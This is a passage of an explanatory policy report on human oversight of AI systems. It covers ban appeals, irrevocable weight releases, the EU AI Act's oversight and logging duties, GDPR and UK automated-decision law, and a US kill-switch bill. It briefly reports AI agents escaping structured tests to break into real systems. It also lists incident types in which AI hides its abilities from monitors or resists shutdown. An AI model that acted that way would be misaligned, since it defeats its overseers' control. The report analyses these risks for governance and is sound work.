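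The rise in the success rate of appeals from 3% to 11% could mean that Anthropic's software became less accurate as it banned more accounts. It could also mean that reviewers became more lenient or that a different kind of user appealed. Some of the appeals decided in early 2026 may have been for bans from 2025.

The totals also leave out how long people broke the rules before Anthropic banned them, and how long wrongly banned users waited to get back in. They count accounts, not people, so someone who opens 20 accounts may appear 20 times, and they omit offenders Anthropic missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who violated its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A good deal of prohibited use therefore lasted long enough to be paid for, and stricter enforcement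 would cost the company money.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in early 2026, but none for banned accounts, appeals or reinstatements. On the company's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a software fault had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, confirmed that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but didn't say how many or whether reviewers had rejected appeals from the people affected. If they had, counting successful appeals would have understated the number of mistakes.

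### What a supplier cannot take back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't do the same for copies people have downloaded. It can delete the file from its website and release a safer version, but anyone who saved the original can keep running and sharing it. A company therefore has more need to find serious faults before publishing weights than before updating a hosted model.

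A supplier may also install a model on a customer's own servers. If the software must regularly renew a licence over the internet, the supplier can disable the model remotely by refusing the renewal. If the servers are cut off from outside networks, the customer has to switch the model off, even if the contract gives the supplier the right to withdraw it.

Customers may have good reasons to want a model that nobody else can switch off. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of an alleged way around their safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the same day and said this was the only way to comply. Anthropic apparently had no way to impose a narrower restriction like the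 one California's DMV placed on Waymo.

Switching the models off took less than a day, but restoring them took much longer. Anthropic was cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations by 27 June (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026), and the Trump administration had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models by 1 July (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). TheStreet (2026) called the episode a 19-day ban. Anthropic had released both models only in the week of the shutdown, so few customers could have come to depend on them.

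Losing an established model could be far more disruptive. If the supplier withdrew the model in the earlier staffing example and people had to handle all 10,000 daily cases, the organisation would need 167 reviewers instead of nine. It could not hire and train the extra reviewers in 19 days, so most cases would wait.

An organisation can prepare by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another supplier. It has to test that model on its own cases and repeat the tests after updates, which costs money even if the main model never fails. Suppliers can help by keeping the previous version available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Advance notice would give customers time to switch, but a model doing serious harm would continue to do it in the meantime.

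## Does the law require an override that exists, or one that is used?

The EU's AI Act mostly requires that an override exist and that somebody competent can use it. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK depends more on what that person did. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown.

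### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and public administration. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the invented benefits office were in the EU, it would be a deployer.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people "can" effectively oversee it. They must also supply it in such a way that the overseers are "enabled" to:

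- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure

"Can" and "enabled" describe a capability. An officer who accepts every recommendation for a year is still enabled to reject one.

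Article 14 also concerns results, since it requires oversight to be "effective" and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if officers accept nearly every wrong recommendation. But the article doesn't define "effective" or set an override rate, catch rate or review time. EU trading rules are stricter about speed, since they require firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately.

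| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | No |
| Article 14(1)–(4) | Provider | A system that people can oversee, override and stop | No |
| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Two people's confirmation of each remote biometric match | Yes |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keeping the system's logs for at least six months | No |
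| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitoring, and suspending a system that may present a risk | Yes |

A deployer using remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, so the exception may cover many users of these systems.

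The logging rules are also stricter for these systems. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires their logs to identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't expressly require the logs of other high-risk systems to record who reviewed an output, what they decided or how long they took. A benefits office could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to calculate its override rate.

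The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic discovered one of its agents' intrusions at least six months after it happened, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have lost the evidence by then.

The duties on deployers come closer to requiring that overrides be used. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says overseers must have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An adviser whose manager prohibits overrides, as some managers in Poland did, doesn't have that authority. "Support" could include enough time to read the file, but the Act doesn't specify this.

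Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions. This helps only if the deployer notices the risk.

The article sets one deadline related to review. Police who use biometric software to search for a suspect in existing footage must usually ask a judge or another authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the related personal data. The deadline applies only to the request, so police may see the results well before anyone reviews the search.

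#### When the rules start, and who will fill the gaps

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that have their own safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

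Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 is vague on these subjects, but the section titles don't show how strict the requirements will be.

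In the meantime, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. An office could use these records to calculate how often its officers depart from the system's recommendation.

### Data-protection law looks at what the person did

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can demand that a human intervene.

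Organisations can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so courts have had to examine whether a person really did. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature alone is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. Evidence that lenders refused nearly everyone with a low score would help a customer's case, although those lenders might have formed their own view and agreed with the score.

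The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review more directly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22. Uber had built its own system, and Hennis points out that Article 22 doesn't divide duties between developer and deployer as the AI Act does (*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026).

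Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to exaggerate how much the reviewer does. The AI Act doesn't create the same incentive, because adding a reviewer doesn't take a system outside its high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

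#### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The regulator, the ICO, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The wording for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives an example from insurance. Calculating a customer's risk score is profiling, and setting the premium from that score without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making.

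Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant automated decisions have been able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced it.

In the benefits office, a claimant would therefore have these rights if the officer clicked "accept" without looking, but not if the officer read the file and made an honest mistake. The claimant can't tell which happened without the office's records. Public bodies are still bound by other rules, such as the Tameside duty in British public law, which Huq discusses. It requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find the relevant information, so an official who signs a recommendation without looking into anything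 may breach it.

Employers must also ensure that a person can influence a hiring decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Even a careful review would fail this test if it started after the rejection letter went out.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance is needed because, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

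### The American kill-switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, notes that this was days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone rogue. But the bill text on Lieu's website (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the sponsors had drafted it before the public knew about the incident.

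The bill covers companies that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include:

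- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
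| Company carries out an order | None; it must confirm compliance "as soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours, while the order remains in force |
| Secretary responds | 5 days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The government would have to verify that the company had carried out the order, for instance by inspecting its premises.

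The bill therefore requires a capability and lets the government compel its use. It doesn't require drills, so the first order could also be the first real test of a company's controls. It also doesn't require a company to stop a dangerous model before an order arrives. The 15-day limit starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it would not have sped up the discovery of Claude's intrusions in April.

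It's unclear whether the bill would cover those intrusions or OpenAI's, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Both companies' agents were taking structured tests when they broke into real systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the test was still under way.

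Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. Narrower controls can prevent unnecessary disruption. In June, controls on individual accounts might have let Anthropic obey the US ban on foreign users without suspending two models for everyone, but only if the company had known which users were foreign nationals.

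The public might learn little about how companies and officials used these powers. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but non-public information from companies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The US House of Representatives' official record lists H.R. 9917 as introduced. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

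### Should a person have to approve every action?

Anthropic argues in its study of agent autonomy that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data support this, since most of its paid testers approved a dangerous command. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells agents, which are more useful when they interrupt people less. The argument is also weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible actions, because that rule would produce far fewer prompts.

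AESIA's advice for high-risk systems is almost the opposite. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. In its examples, a doctor checks each insulin dose before a patient takes it, and an official decides each family's application for aid.

Approving every action may work for one doctor's patients but not for a busy office. In the earlier staffing example, nine reviewers handled 500 of the 10,000 daily outputs. If they had to approve all 10,000, they would have about 19 seconds for each. Unless the office hired another 158 reviewers, the law would cause the rubber-stamping it was meant to prevent.

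Vague duties can have the same result. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An auditor's checklist might include items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer knows about automation bias". An organisation could tick every box and still have reviewers who miss most errors. It could also justify its choices afterwards as the best available.

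Some organisations prepare even less evidence than that. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams that need to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that a few of its 30 agents had no publicly documented way to stop them, although they could act autonomously. Those agents may have had undocumented stop controls.

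Anthropic opposes rules that dictate one form of oversight, while Langer and colleagues worry about rules that nobody can test. A law could address both concerns by leaving the form of oversight open and requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. Langer and colleagues describe a test for this, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers check whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

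Such tests need expertise, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need repeating when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and testing people where the checklist leaves doubt. For a test with 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones, writing realistic errors would probably be harder than finding time for the reviews, which would take 20 hours at six minutes each. If reviewers caught 90 of the errors, their true catch rate would plausibly be between about 82% and 95%.

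### Could organisations game disclosure rules?

None of these laws requires organisations to publish their override rates, seeded-test results or review latency. Requiring them to do so would give outsiders something to check, but organisations could improve each figure without improving their reviews:

| Figure | How to improve it without better review | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
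| Override rate | Count small edits as overrides, or reject some outputs at random | Report changed decisions separately, and have outsiders recheck a random sample |
| Share of seeded errors caught | Plant obvious errors, warn reviewers, or publish only the best result | Let outsiders choose the errors and dates, and publish every test |
| Review latency | Start the clock late, or approve cases unread | Measure from the output until the decision takes effect, and report how many reviews miss the intervention window |

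An override rate proves little without the error rate, and it depends on what counts as an override. If officers review 1,000 letters, reverse the decision in 20 and correct the wording of another 80, the office could report a rate of 2% or 10%. California's abandoned count of driverless-car disengagements had a similar weakness.

Seeded tests provide better evidence, but their results depend heavily on which errors are planted. The *EduPanel* experts would catch 55% of the errors in a test with only the larger ones, and 42% in a test with equal numbers of larger and smaller ones.

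Selective publication can be just as misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors on average, and their employer runs five tests with 20 errors each. The reviewers have about a 43% chance of catching at least 85% of the errors in at least one test, and the employer could publish only that result.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real mistake. Reviewers in a test environment may guess they are being tested and pay more attention than usual. The ICO's "mystery shopping" could give a more realistic result if reviewers don't expect it.

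An organisation can choose when to start measuring latency, so the figure is less objective than it looks. If the benefits office measured from when the officer opened the case, it would leave out the wait in the queue and report a latency of four hours instead of 57.

Publishing all three figures together would prevent some of this. Reviewers who reject everything would catch every seeded error but have a 100% override rate, and reviewers who approve everything unread would have a short latency but catch no errors. An organisation could still combine quick approvals with obvious seeded errors, so someone independent should choose the errors. That person would have to keep them secret until after the test, but could give the regulator a copy in advance.
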